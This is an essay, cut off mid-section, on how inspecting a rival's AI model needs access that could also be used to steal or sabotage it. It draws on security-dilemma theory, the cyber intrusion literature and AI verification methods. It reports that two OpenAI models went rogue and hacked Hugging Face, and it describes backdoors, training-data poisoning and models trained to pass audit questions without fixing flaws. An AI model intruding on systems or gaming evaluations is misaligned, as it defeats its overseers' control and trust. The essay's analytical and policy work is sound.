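# The Cybersecurity Dilemma When Inspecting a Rival AI Requires the Access Needed to Subvert It

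## The security dilemma and what it means to inspect an AI system

In the cybersecurity dilemma, one rival breaks into another's computer network to protect itself, and the rival that discovers the break-in cannot tell whether it is defensive or preparation for an attack. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) describes this problem between states. It also arises when the network holds an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the intruder wants to know whether that system is dangerous.

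Suppose a government laboratory, A, hears that its rival B has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software without human help. A could ask B, but would have no reason to believe the answer. So A's operators break into B's network, copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and test the copy on their own computers. They change nothing in B's network. A month later, B's security staff find traces of the intrusion. They can tell from the logs that an outsider reached the weights and roughly when, but not why. They may also be unable to rule out that the outsider altered something or left a way to get back in.

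Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, divide a predicament like B's into two dilemmas. B must first decide what A was doing, which is the dilemma of interpretation, and then whether to threaten or reassure A, which is the dilemma of response. B makes an enemy of A if it retaliates when A only wanted to know how it compared, but loses time it could have used for repairs if it ignores preparation for sabotage.

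### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". His paper *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) starts from groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape theirs. Its neighbours then feel less safe and do the same, even if no group is greedy.

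The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians looking back often find two parties, each partly in the right, caught in a predicament that brought them into conflict. Booth and Wheeler read Butterfield as saying that leaders can never enter into the fear that others have of them. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and cannot see how anyone could think otherwise. Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this suspicion, but Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz and the nuclear age.

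Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes for its own security make other states less secure, and most later work uses this formulation. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large threatened any state with a coast, a colony or seaborne trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis then asked, "why are we not all dead?" Much of the answer was that the dilemma is stronger in some conditions than in others, depending on two variables.

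One variable is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. This depends partly on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, arms races tend to die down, because each reaction can be smaller than the move that provoked it. It also depends on whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked. European leaders before 1914 believed it was better to strike first, which gave them strong reasons to hurry once war seemed likely. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

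The other variable is whether offensive and defensive postures look different. A fortress cannot be used to invade a neighbour, but a land-based nuclear missile can be used either to retaliate against cities or to destroy the other side's missiles before launch, so a rival learns little about its owner's intentions by looking at it. Jervis thought the submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were closer to the fortress. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not suited to hunting other submarines, so each side could build them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

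Many diplomats doubted that anyone could separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the interwar disarmament talks, held that the character of a weapon depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis granted that many cases are unclear but maintained that some are not. One of his rules of thumb is that weapons and strategies that need surprise to work are almost always offensive. A's entry into B's network needed secrecy, so a defender who applies this rule will classify it as offensive, even though A entered to carry out a check.

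Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors, and crises tend towards war | The dilemma operates, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning | Doubly stable |

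Jervis judged that most of history is closest to the top right, and that Europe before the First World War more than slightly resembled the top left. A and B are on the left if stealing or corrupting a model is easier than guarding it, and in the top row if copying a model to test it looks the same as copying it to sabotage it.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, doubts that the variables matter this much. He argues that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If that is right, making an inspection look harmless would do less to calm two great powers than Jervis's scheme implies. It might still help a good deal between smaller rivals.

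The dilemma also depends on how vulnerable a state is. Jervis held that the fear of being exploited, of cooperating while the other side cheats, drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state can wait for clearer evidence before it reacts only if it can absorb a harmful surprise. Otherwise, it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. B's vulnerability depends on how much it relies on the model. B would have time to investigate an intrusion into a research prototype, but might not if the model already ran its network defences.

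Jervis counted inspection among the cures for the security dilemma. When each side is willing to cooperate as long as the other does, inspection relieves immediate worries and warns of later dangers, though even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful. This works well if inspection does no harm, as when an inspector counts the warships in a harbour, but an inspector who examines an AI model may leave with a copy of it.

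How B should react depends on which of two models of conflict fits the case. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict in which each side's hostile conduct provokes more from the other. In the spiral model, both parties mainly want safety and mistake each other's precautions for aggression, so threats make matters worse and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one party is aggressive and takes concessions for weakness, so firmness helps and reassurance makes matters worse. Jervis gives an example for each. France's hard line towards Germany in the 1920s may have fed the hostility it was meant to contain, while Britain, partly because of what it believed about the causes of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Knowing about the security dilemma therefore doesn't in itself protect a state, since it makes the state more likely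 to mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour.

### The parts of an AI system

"Inspecting an AI" can mean looking at several different things, which often sit on different machines under the care of different people.

- **Training data** is the text, code, images and recorded tasks from which a model learns. It shows what the model had the chance to learn, for example whether the collection included working attack software.
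- **Training code** is the set of programs that run the learning, including any rules that score the model's answers. The scoring rules show what the developers rewarded.
- **Weights** are the result of training. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights, suitable chips and some software can run the model without its owner.
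- **Chips and network** are the processors that train and run the model and the links between them. They show how much computing power a project is using, and when.
- **The deployed service** is the model as its users meet it, surrounded by standing instructions, filters and tools such as a web browser.

Which part of an AI system an inspector needs to examine depends on what they want to know. Someone who wants to know whether B is training a much larger model than it admits can learn a lot from the chips and almost nothing from the public service. Someone who wants to know whether the current model would help with a cyberattack needs the model itself, with and without its filters. The weights are a very long list of numbers, so an inspector can't look up in them what the model is for and has to run the model to learn most of what they want to know.

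### Four kinds of access

Query access lets an inspector send inputs to a model and see its outputs. For example, the inspector might ask B's model to break into a practice computer a hundred times, then count how often it succeeds.

Read access is the ability to copy weights, data or code. An inspector with copies of both the weights and a dataset could test B's claim that the model was trained on that dataset. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives this as an example of a verification problem.

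Run access lets an inspector run its own programs on a rival's machines. The inspector might install a program in B's data centre that records how many chips are working on a single training run, or one that measures activity inside the model while it answers questions. The weights can stay where they are, but B has to allow the inspector's software on its computers.

Write access lets an inspector alter the model, and honest evaluators have a good reason to ask for it. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. One way to find out is to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples so that its weights change. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that this helps bring out hidden harmful behaviour and so gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can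 do. A careful inspector would fine-tune a separate copy, but B would then have to trust the barrier between that copy and the model in service.

The same paper sorts access differently, by how much of the model's interior an outside evaluator can reach. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of internal states, and white-box access opens the internals in full. The grey-box level also includes fine-tuning on custom data, so it groups looking at a model with changing it. That grouping matters little when a developer has chosen its evaluator, but rivals would argue mostly about the difference between looking and changing, which a scale of visibility does not capture.

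In practice the four kinds also overlap. Once A has copied B's weights, it can query and alter the copy on its own machines without affecting B's model. But to take the copy covertly, A usually has to run programs on B's machines, often from an account that can change files as well as read them. When B reviews its logs, it has to consider everything the intruder could have done, even if A used only read access.

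### Covert and agreed inspection, theft and subversion

A inspected B covertly, without its knowledge or consent. In an agreed inspection, B gives A access on terms both have accepted, perhaps in a treaty or contract. Some cases fall in between. If B sells its model as a public service, A's staff can open an account and question the model like any other customer, and B has agreed to serve them but not really to be inspected.

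A covert inspection gives B no time to prepare, so it is harder for B to present a harmless model and hide the dangerous one. An agreed inspection gives B that time, but it also lets B watch the inspector, limit the access and know the purpose of the visit. Agreed inspections are still risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* raises the concern that verification work could require each side to disclose sensitive facts about its technology, or could uncover properties of a model that its own developers did not know about and so give a rival an advantage.

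B has reason to fear both theft and subversion by a visitor. If A steals the weights, B's model still works as before, but B no longer has it to itself. In subversion, A covertly changes the model or exploits its flaws so that it fails or serves someone else, while B continues to rely on it. Arnold (2025) warns in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the most advanced American AI research is vulnerable to both theft and sabotage, and considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are already targeting the laboratories.

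A theft can also help the thief prepare a subversion, because the thief can search the stolen copy for weaknesses in private. A's copying really was a test, but it left A with a copy it could use this way if relations worsened. B would be right to worry about that even if it fully believed A's explanation.

### Who the rivals may be

The rivals are usually states, and some strategists already expect states to both watch and sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Under their strategy, the same government would surveil rival projects and prepare cyberattacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a state might want to sabotage a rival's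 project not only from fear of conquest but also because it fears that the rival will build a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend. That second fear also gives the state a strong reason to inspect the model first.

Companies have their own reasons to probe each other. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) say AI companies based in China are using distillation against leading American models. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's outputs, so even query access can give a rival something valuable. Two companies in the same country can take each other to court, so they are not in the lawless condition that Herz described, but an American and a Chinese company are much closer to it.

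Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, criticised Buchanan for giving states priority over everyone else who can break into a network. Those others now include AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its models had gone rogue and hacked into Hugging Face, another technology company (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). The incident is evidence that AI systems can carry out such an intrusion, but not that they would do so to check on a rival. Still, two AI systems with divergent goals, whether from different owners or from training that went wrong, could each have reason to find out what the other is able and inclined to do. Herz's argument requires only that each party can harm the other and that neither can count on a higher authority for protection, so the parties need not be governments.

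## Why a defensive intrusion looks like preparation for attack

B could not tell from its logs why A had copied the model. According to Buchanan, any state that finds a foreign intruder in an important network faces much the same uncertainty, because an intruder who plans an attack and one who only wants to defend itself need similar access. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that wants to be able to attack a network has to break into it long before the attack.
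2. A state that only wants to defend its own networks also gains from breaking into those of its rivals.
3. A state that finds an intruder in an important network has reason to fear it, whatever the intruder intends.
4. Two states can therefore each feel threatened by the other even if neither has hostile aims.

### Attackers have to break in early

The Modern War Institute's review *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) lists Buchanan's eight stages of an intrusion. The intruders choose a target (target acquisition), build their tools (development) and get permission from their superiors (authorisation). They then break into a first machine (entry), set up a hidden channel to send it instructions (command and control) and move from there to the machines that matter (pivoting). Only then do they run the code that carries out their purpose (payload activation) and check that it worked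 (confirmation).

A's operators went through these stages to copy B's weights, using a payload that copied files. If they had wanted to sabotage the model, the payload would have altered files, but every earlier stage could have been the same.

Getting in takes far more time and effort than the last two stages, partly because an attack that does serious damage to a chosen target has to fit that target. Buchanan explains that attackers usually need access in advance to study the system, and sometimes build a replica of it to test their code. The resulting code is hard to use against anything else. Much of the work on a cyber weapon has to happen inside the rival's network, whereas a state can develop and test a missile at home.

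*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), an article on how hacking could push a crisis between the United States and China towards war, gives several examples of attacks that depended on earlier reconnaissance. Stuxnet, the malicious code that manipulated Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed months and perhaps years of it. The security company Kaspersky found that spying software had reached Iranian targets before the attack code did, and the attackers used what it collected to write code for those particular centrifuges. The same code would have been useless against North Korean ones. When hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, investigators concluded that the hackers' greatest strength was their patience in learning how the network worked, rather than their tools.

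The main exception is the denial-of-service attack, which overloads a website or service with traffic. Iranian hackers did this to American banks in 2012 without first getting inside the banks' networks, but they did little lasting harm.

A state may prepare an attack it hopes never to carry out. In Operation Nitro Zeus, as Kello recounts from the book, American hackers broke into Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems and the Fordo nuclear facility. They did so early in the Obama administration, in case diplomacy failed to limit Iran's uranium enrichment. The United States was still trying to avoid a war, but Iranian officials who found the intruders in their air defences would have had little reason to think so.

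Buchanan argues that a cyber operation doesn't gather momentum as a conventional one does, because intruders with a secure foothold can wait as long as they like before using it. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Buchanan, the political scientist Rebecca Slayton objects that waiting is risky. A foothold is hard to keep in a system without an internet connection. Defenders also become more likely to find it as time passes, and they may accidentally disable it when they update their software.

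Slayton's objection doesn't refute the premise, since attackers still have to enter early. But if footholds decay, their presence is more worrying for the target, because an attacker may be tempted to use a foothold before it stops working.

### Defenders gain from breaking in too

In the mid-2000s the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, was trying to protect government networks from Chinese hackers, including a group it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. Buchanan recounts, from a document leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency's network defenders asked its hacking unit for help. The unit got into machines that the group was using as stepping stones and watched it work. It then broke into five of the computers from which the group launched its operations.

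The Americans found the source code of the group's new tools on those computers, along with information about future targets, including biographies of White House officials. A defender can use this kind of material to block traffic from the servers the hackers use, program its systems to recognise their code, and warn the people they plan to target. If it learns of a software flaw they are about to exploit, it can ask the manufacturer for a fix. By 2011 the NSA had an automated system that used such intelligence to block 28 categories of threat. In one case its defenders foresaw and stopped a Chinese intrusion against four senior military leaders.

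These are the NSA's own accounts of its successes. They are good evidence that breaking into a rival's network can help a defender, but they don't show how often it does, or whether the agency could have done as well by putting the same effort into its own networks.

Another possible objection is that only a few states are skilled enough to hack the hackers. Buchanan replies that the United States and its partners probably need to do this less than other states, because they already collect so much from the internet's central cables and switches. Canada's intelligence agency, for example, had more than 200 sensors around the world to detect threats. A state without this advantage must rely more on breaking into its rivals' machines.

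Defensive intrusion has no close equivalent among conventional forces. A state could improve its defences by stationing troops in a rival's territory, where they would see an invasion being prepared, but everyone would treat their arrival as an invasion. Kello notes that spy satellites can instead follow troop movements without entering anyone's territory, whereas a state can judge a rival's cyber capabilities only by getting deep into its networks and staying there.

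The Modern War Institute's reviewer adds that defenders might also break in to find out who attacked them. The reviewer asks how else the American government could have known that North Korea was behind the attack on Sony Pictures. If that is right, states that want to punish the correct culprit have to use the method Buchanan warns about.

Slayton thinks Buchanan's premise is too narrow. Buchanan defines the cybersecurity dilemma in terms of states that intrude to protect their own cybersecurity, but states usually have wider aims. The United States and Israel launched a cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant to keep Israel safe from an Iranian nuclear weapon without bombing the plant, not to make their own networks safer. China conducts industrial espionage mostly for economic and military gain.

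This criticism of the definition is fair, but it makes the premise apply to more cases. A state has many reasons short of aggression to look inside a rival's network. State A, for example, broke into B's network because it was worried about a model, and it might have done so even if its own network were perfectly secure.

### The target has reason to fear what it finds

An intruder who only wants to look around usually has enough access to do damage. Buchanan points to the attacks on the oil company Saudi Aramco, Sony Pictures and the Sands casino company, in which hackers wiped files from company computers. These attacks were less harmful than a carefully tailored operation, but they needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

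Intruders can also change their minds. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the hackers behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine were spying at first and only later decided to attack. Defenders may see no sign of such a change.

According to Buchanan, the target's leaders are likely to judge an intrusion by how much they trust the intruding state, how important the network is, and how dangerous they think intrusions are in general. These factors have little to do with what the intruder did. Technical clues can help a little, but Buchanan and Cunningham know of none that is foolproof.

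The intruder can't easily clear up the confusion either. If A admits that it broke in and explains why, B can use that information to remove A from its systems, so A has a reason to stay quiet. Even if A promises to do no harm, B knows that A could later use the same access to cause harm.

Kello points out another difference from the older security dilemma. In the past, rivals doubted each other's intentions but usually had reliable information about each other's weapons. In cyberspace they often lack reliable information about either. A state may know that its rivals have offensive tools, and some governments, including Britain's, have openly said that they do. But the state doesn't know how powerful those tools are or which systems they are meant for. It can find out only by breaking into a rival's systems, which frightens the rival.

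Jon Lindsay, another political scientist in the roundtable, criticized this premise most sharply. He accepted that spying and sabotage are hard to tell apart but doubted that this is as dangerous as Buchanan suggests. He argued that hackers whose sabotage fails reveal their methods and so lose the chance to keep spying with them. Hackers who only spy risk losing their sources, but they can rebuild those with some effort, and they don't necessarily signal hostility. Networks are such good places to collect secrets that an intruder will often prefer to leave them running.

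A target that understood this would have some reason to assume it had found a spy. The same reasoning applies to A and B to some extent. A will want to see B's next model as well as this one, and would probably lose that chance if B caught it tampering. But the reasoning is weaker if A believes one particular model is about to give B a decisive lead, since A might then think stopping the model was worth losing its sources.

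Lindsay also argued that discovering an intruder can make a state more cautious. If the target learns from the intrusion that its rival would have a decisive advantage in a war, it is better off making concessions than fighting.

Buchanan conceded that no state had yet launched a physical strike in response to a cyber attack. He was less confident that this would last, because officials had misread intrusions before. In the late 1990s Russian spies stole information from unclassified American military networks, in a campaign investigators called Moonlight Maze. The deputy secretary of defence told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In 1998 senior officials feared that another set of intrusions, Solar Sunrise, was a prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers, but the culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who were doing it for fun.

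These two cases support the claim that states misread intrusions, but neither mistake led to a fight. Buchanan worries about officials making the same mistake during a crisis, when they would have less time and more reason to expect an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham distinguish fearing an intrusion from deciding to use force. A state might strike because it sees the intrusion as a serious threat or because it already had other reasons to fight. It might hold back because it thinks the intruder is bluffing, or because it takes the threat seriously but has stronger reasons to avoid a war.

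In Solar Sunrise, uncertainty about who was behind the intrusion made officials more afraid, because they blamed the enemy they already had in mind. Nina Kollars, who studies military technology, objected that such uncertainty might instead calm matters down. She pointed out that skilled hackers move in and out of government work, so a state that finds an intruder may not know whether a government sent the intruder, encouraged the intrusion or merely benefited from it. The state may then hesitate to retaliate against a government that may have had nothing to do with the intrusion.

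Buchanan agreed that research should look beyond states, but thought Kollars overrated individuals. Only a state can get secret cooperation from telephone companies or, as China did in 2015, use the system that censors its internet to attack GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

### Why neither side needs hostile aims

Together, the premises lead to a loop in which each state is only trying to protect itself. One state breaks into another's network to see what tools it has. The other finds the intruder, fears an attack and breaks into the first state's network to learn more. The first state then has evidence of the threat it was worried about.

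Under Jervis's scheme, two states could escape the security dilemma if defence had the advantage or if defensive moves looked different from offensive ones. Buchanan's book rejects both possibilities for cyberspace, along with two others that scholars have proposed. Rivals would find it hard to believe states that tried to show restraint through arms control or defensive doctrines. Democracies are supposed to reassure each other by being open, but their confidence in their own political systems may blind them to how threatening they look.

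Much of the roundtable concerned whether offence has the advantage. Slayton criticised Buchanan for assuming that it does, even though he had spent a chapter on how hard offensive operations are. She argued that the balance has to be worked out separately for each pair of rivals. Breaking into an office network connected to the internet is much easier than breaking into an isolated one in a hostile country, and a well-run organisation can defend itself more cheaply than a badly run one.

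Buchanan replied that he agreed and had never meant to claim that offence has a general advantage. Kello had read the book the same way as Slayton, so the text was probably less clear on this than Buchanan remembered. Buchanan's main reply was that the dilemma arises if policymakers believe offence has the advantage, whether or not it does. He found this belief among senior American officials and in Chinese military doctrine.

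It therefore matters where the belief comes from. Slayton observed that officials who warn about the power of cyber attacks are often also asking for money and authority to conduct them, and that security companies sell more when their customers are frightened. These officials and companies may be sincere but wrong, in which case some of the fear would come from domestic politics and business, and better behaviour by the rival would do little to reduce it.

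### Buchanan's proposed remedies

Buchanan recommends that states improve their ordinary defences, build trust with rivals, take steps on their own that show they want stability, and announce in advance how they will respond to serious intrusions.

Better defences would leave a state with fewer intrusions to misread as preparation for attack, because many successful intrusions are not very sophisticated. In 2015 hackers stole personal data on millions of American government employees from the Office of Personnel Management. The Modern War Institute attributes the breach largely to outdated systems and the lack of two-factor authentication.

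The steps a state takes on its own are meant to require a sacrifice, so that rivals have a reason to believe them. A state might support stronger encryption, or tell software makers about zero-day flaws, which are flaws the makers don't yet know about. Either step makes its own spying harder. A could similarly tell B about any weakness it found in the copied model. That would make B safer and give up one of A's ways to attack, but A would also have to admit it stole the model.

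Reviewers doubted that states would go this far. Kello stressed that arms control depends on verification, and that code is almost weightless and so very hard to count or track. The Modern War Institute's reviewer thought it unlikely that the United States would restrict itself, and asked whether trust-building measures from the Cold War apply to cyberspace. Buchanan claims only that the dilemma can be eased.

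### When AI defends the network

Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, extended the argument to network defenses that use machine learning, which is AI that learns from data or from trial and error. Some of these systems sort files into harmless and malicious, and others look for unusual activity. More ambitious ones, mostly still in academic research at the time, would rearrange a network to confuse or trap an intruder.

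Hoffman makes two assumptions without estimating how likely they are to hold. The first is that machine learning can provide sophisticated, automated network defence on a large scale, at least for leading powers such as the United States and China. The second is that the weaknesses researchers had already found in machine learning will persist in the main methods then in use. Hoffman presents what follows as a possible worst case.

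The weaknesses come from how these systems learn. A model trained on many malicious and harmless files picks up patterns that separate the two, but some of those patterns may be accidents of the data. The security firm Skylight Cyber found that the model in Cylance's antivirus product associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. The researchers got most of their malicious samples past the product by attaching those strings to them.

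Skylight could do this because the product was on sale. A state that wants to get past the defences of a rival's military network usually can't buy a copy. It could train a substitute model and develop attacks on that, but whether they also fool the real model depends on how similar the two are. It could test the real model repeatedly, but this may alert the defenders. Attacks are much more reliable when the attacker knows the model's weights, design and training data, information Hoffman calls "box knowledge". The best way to get this information may be to break into the systems where the rival trains the model.

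An attacker that gets in at that stage can create a weakness instead of looking for one. It might poison the training data by planting misleading examples, or give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Developers often build new models by adapting existing ones, so a backdoor in one model can spread to others. The attacker has to do this before the rival puts the model into service, possibly long before any conflict.

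Defenders can't fix a machine learning model as easily as ordinary software, which its maker can usually patch. The model needs further training, and training it to resist one kind of deception can leave it open to another. Hoffman cites a team of researchers who defeated 13 defences that had seemed to work. If no model can resist every attack, a defender has to choose which attacks to prepare for, and it can choose better if it knows what its rival is planning.

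That gives the defender a reason to break into the rival's network. If it obtains the rival's actual methods there, it can train its model against them. It may not need to retrain the model, because ordinary security software can block a piece of malicious code once someone supplies a description of it. This is quicker than retraining, and the speed would matter if an attack seemed close.

So both sides gain from breaking in early, as in Buchanan's original argument, but each intrusion now alarms the target more. Hoffman describes a state that breaks into a rival's training environment and copies a defensive model. The state may want the copy only to improve its own defences, but the rival may fear that the state has reverse-engineered the model and found out how to defeat it. The rival can't quickly check, since it doesn't know every flaw in its own model, and during a crisis it may assume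 that the model has been compromised.

Hoffman also considers two ways the forecast could be wrong. Researchers might learn to make models that reliably resist deception, much as cryptographers eventually learned to make strong codes. Defenders would then have less need to study attackers in advance, but attackers would have more reason to sabotage models during development because they could no longer count on beating finished ones. Alternatively, machine learning might remain so easy to fool that attackers don't need early access, and defenders would then want it even more.

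The technical part of Hoffman's case rests on experiments and is stronger than the political part. Nobody had yet seen states break into each other's networks for these reasons on the scale Hoffman imagines. In 2021 companies were using machine learning mainly for narrow tasks that helped human defenders.

### The argument for any rival AI

A worried about B's model as a possible means of attack, not as a network defence. Rivals may have similar worries about AI systems that design weapons, advise commanders or do scientific research. To cover all of these, and rivals that are not states, the argument needs more general premises:

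1. **Checking needs inside access.** A party that wants to know what a rival's AI can do, or what its owner means it to do, can't learn enough from outside. It has to reach the weights, the training data or the machines.
2. **Inside access supplies the means of subversion.** Whoever can examine the AI closely enough to check it can also change it, or learn how to make it fail.
3. **The inspected party can't tell which the inspecting party intends.** Checking and preparing to subvert leave similar traces, and one can turn into the other.
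4. **Each side responds with secrecy or counter-intrusion.** It hides its AI more carefully, breaks into the rival's systems to check on the rival's AI, or does both.

If all four hold, two rivals who want nothing more than reassurance will make each other less safe by looking for it.

The intruder here is after something different from the intruder in Buchanan's argument. The Americans who broke into BYZANTINE CANDOR's computers were looking for things people had written down, such as lists of targets and the code of new tools. B may have no document that says everything its model can do, because B's own staff may not know. A therefore has to test the model itself, which suggests that checking an AI takes deeper access than reading a rival's plans. The model is also what a saboteur would want to corrupt.

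Removing the intruder also achieves less than it would in an ordinary network. There, defenders who find a foothold can close it and change the system, which makes much of what the intruder learned out of date. A's copy of the weights, however, stays useful for as long as B keeps using that model or others built from it. B could retrain the model, but Hoffman's point about retraining applies here too, and B would not know which weaknesses A had found.

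The restated premises also cover inspections that B has agreed to, because none of the first three mentions secrecy. Buchanan wrote about covert intrusions, where the secrecy is itself alarming. But if an invited inspector needs access to B's weights and could use it to subvert the model, B has a reason to refuse even an inspection that would have proved B innocent. In the last premise, the dilemma can therefore do harm through refusal as well as retaliation. When B refuses, A can't tell whether B fears sabotage or is hiding a dangerous model, so A has more reason to break in.

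The argument holds if outside checks leave A with doubts it can't accept and B can't rule out subversion in the time it has, even if the premises have exceptions. It fails if A can learn what it needs by sending questions to B's public service, because A then has no reason to break in. It also fails if engineers can build an inspection that reveals the answer without allowing interference, because B can then let A look. And it may fail if Lindsay is right that rivals learn to tolerate each other's spies, since A and B could then probe each other for years without either doing much about it.

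## How much access it takes to check a rival AI

The first premise of the restated argument is that A can't learn enough about B's model from outside. Whether that is true depends on which claim A wants to check. The table lists five claims B might make, starting with the one that takes the least access to check.

| B's claim | Least access for a useful check | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
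| We have trained nothing above the agreed size | None to the AI itself: satellite images, power use, trade records | B may have hidden or split up the computing |
| Our model refuses to help with cyberattacks | Query access | A may not have found the request that gets past the refusal |
| The model you tested is the one we use | Run access to the machines in service | B may have machines A doesn't know about |
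| The model couldn't carry out such an attack even if someone pushed it | Write access to a copy | A may have pushed in the wrong way |
| The model has no hidden objective or backdoor | All of these, plus training data and records | No known method gives a reliable answer |

### The size of a training run

A state can watch for very large training runs without access to a rival's models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) describes ten ways to detect a training run or data centre that breaks an agreement. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, reports from insiders, measurements of electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence. Thousands of chips running together draw a lot of power and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. A state that doesn't make its own chips has to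 import them.

Electricity use puts a rough ceiling on how much computing a site can do. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, and that the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A site drawing 150 megawatts could then run about 100,000 chips. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

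That is about thirty times the roughly 10²⁵ that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. If B's chips were twice as efficient as A assumed, A's estimate would be half the true figure. A also wouldn't know whether the site had been training one large model or answering questions from millions of customers.

B can make the estimate harder by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake, putting the data centre inside a power station or spreading the work over many small sites. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations, and suggest combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another. Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, but they would probably need hardware that logs its own activity to find out what the chips have been computing.

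Some of these outside checks also involve breaking in. For example, A could measure B's electricity use by obtaining data from its power grid through espionage. B would have good reason to fear an intruder there, since hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 by breaking into the grid's control systems. A would alarm B less by relying on satellites and customs records.

### How the model behaves

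A can begin to check whether B's model refuses dangerous requests by sending it some. Outside auditors of the leading models mostly had only this kind of access when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) first argued that it was not enough.

They mainly argue that questioning a model can prove that it has a flaw but not that it has none. Nobody can try every input, because models read text in short pieces called tokens, and there are vastly more possible strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. Inspectors therefore have to guess which questions matter, and their guesses affect what they find. Inspectors also can't test the model separately from the filters around it, so they may attribute safe behavior to the model when it comes from a filter that B could switch off.

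Casper and colleagues add that developers who know the test questions can train a model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. This is a bigger problem between rivals than between a company and an auditor it has hired, because B has a strong motive to learn A's questions and can read any that A sends to B's service.

An inspector with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input, or to the model's internal activity, would change the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. Without the weights, an inspector has to approximate this with many queries. However, Casper and colleagues also report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. So A may be able to find some of B's weaknesses without access to B's weights.

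*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for any informative audit. Query access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and provides evidence of how the actual system behaves. That last advantage requires the inspector to query the system people really use. An auditor can often assume that a company that wants a fair audit will provide that system, but A can't assume that B will.

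Competing companies have tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025. Companies that already sell access to their models give up relatively little by letting a competitor query those models, but a military laboratory with no public service would give up more.

### Which model is in use

B could let A question a harmless model while running a different one on its military network. Even on a public service, B could recognise the inspectors' accounts and send their questions to a safer model. A could ask the same questions from disguised accounts and compare the answers, but it would learn nothing this way about a model that B keeps off the internet.

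A firmer check is to compare the weights. B could publish a cryptographic commitment to the model that A tested, which is a short code calculated from the weights that doesn't reveal them. Someone would then have to recalculate the code from the weights on the machines B actually uses. If B had changed even one number, the two codes wouldn't match. A doesn't need a copy of the weights, but it does need to run a program on B's machines or trust the equipment that runs it.

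Such a check covers only the machines A knows about. To be confident that B has no second model running elsewhere, A has to go back to counting chips and measuring power. A finished model can run at a small site, which would be harder to find than the site where the model was trained.

### What the model could do if pushed

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by further training, called unlearning, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an inspector can tell whether unlearning has removed the knowledge.

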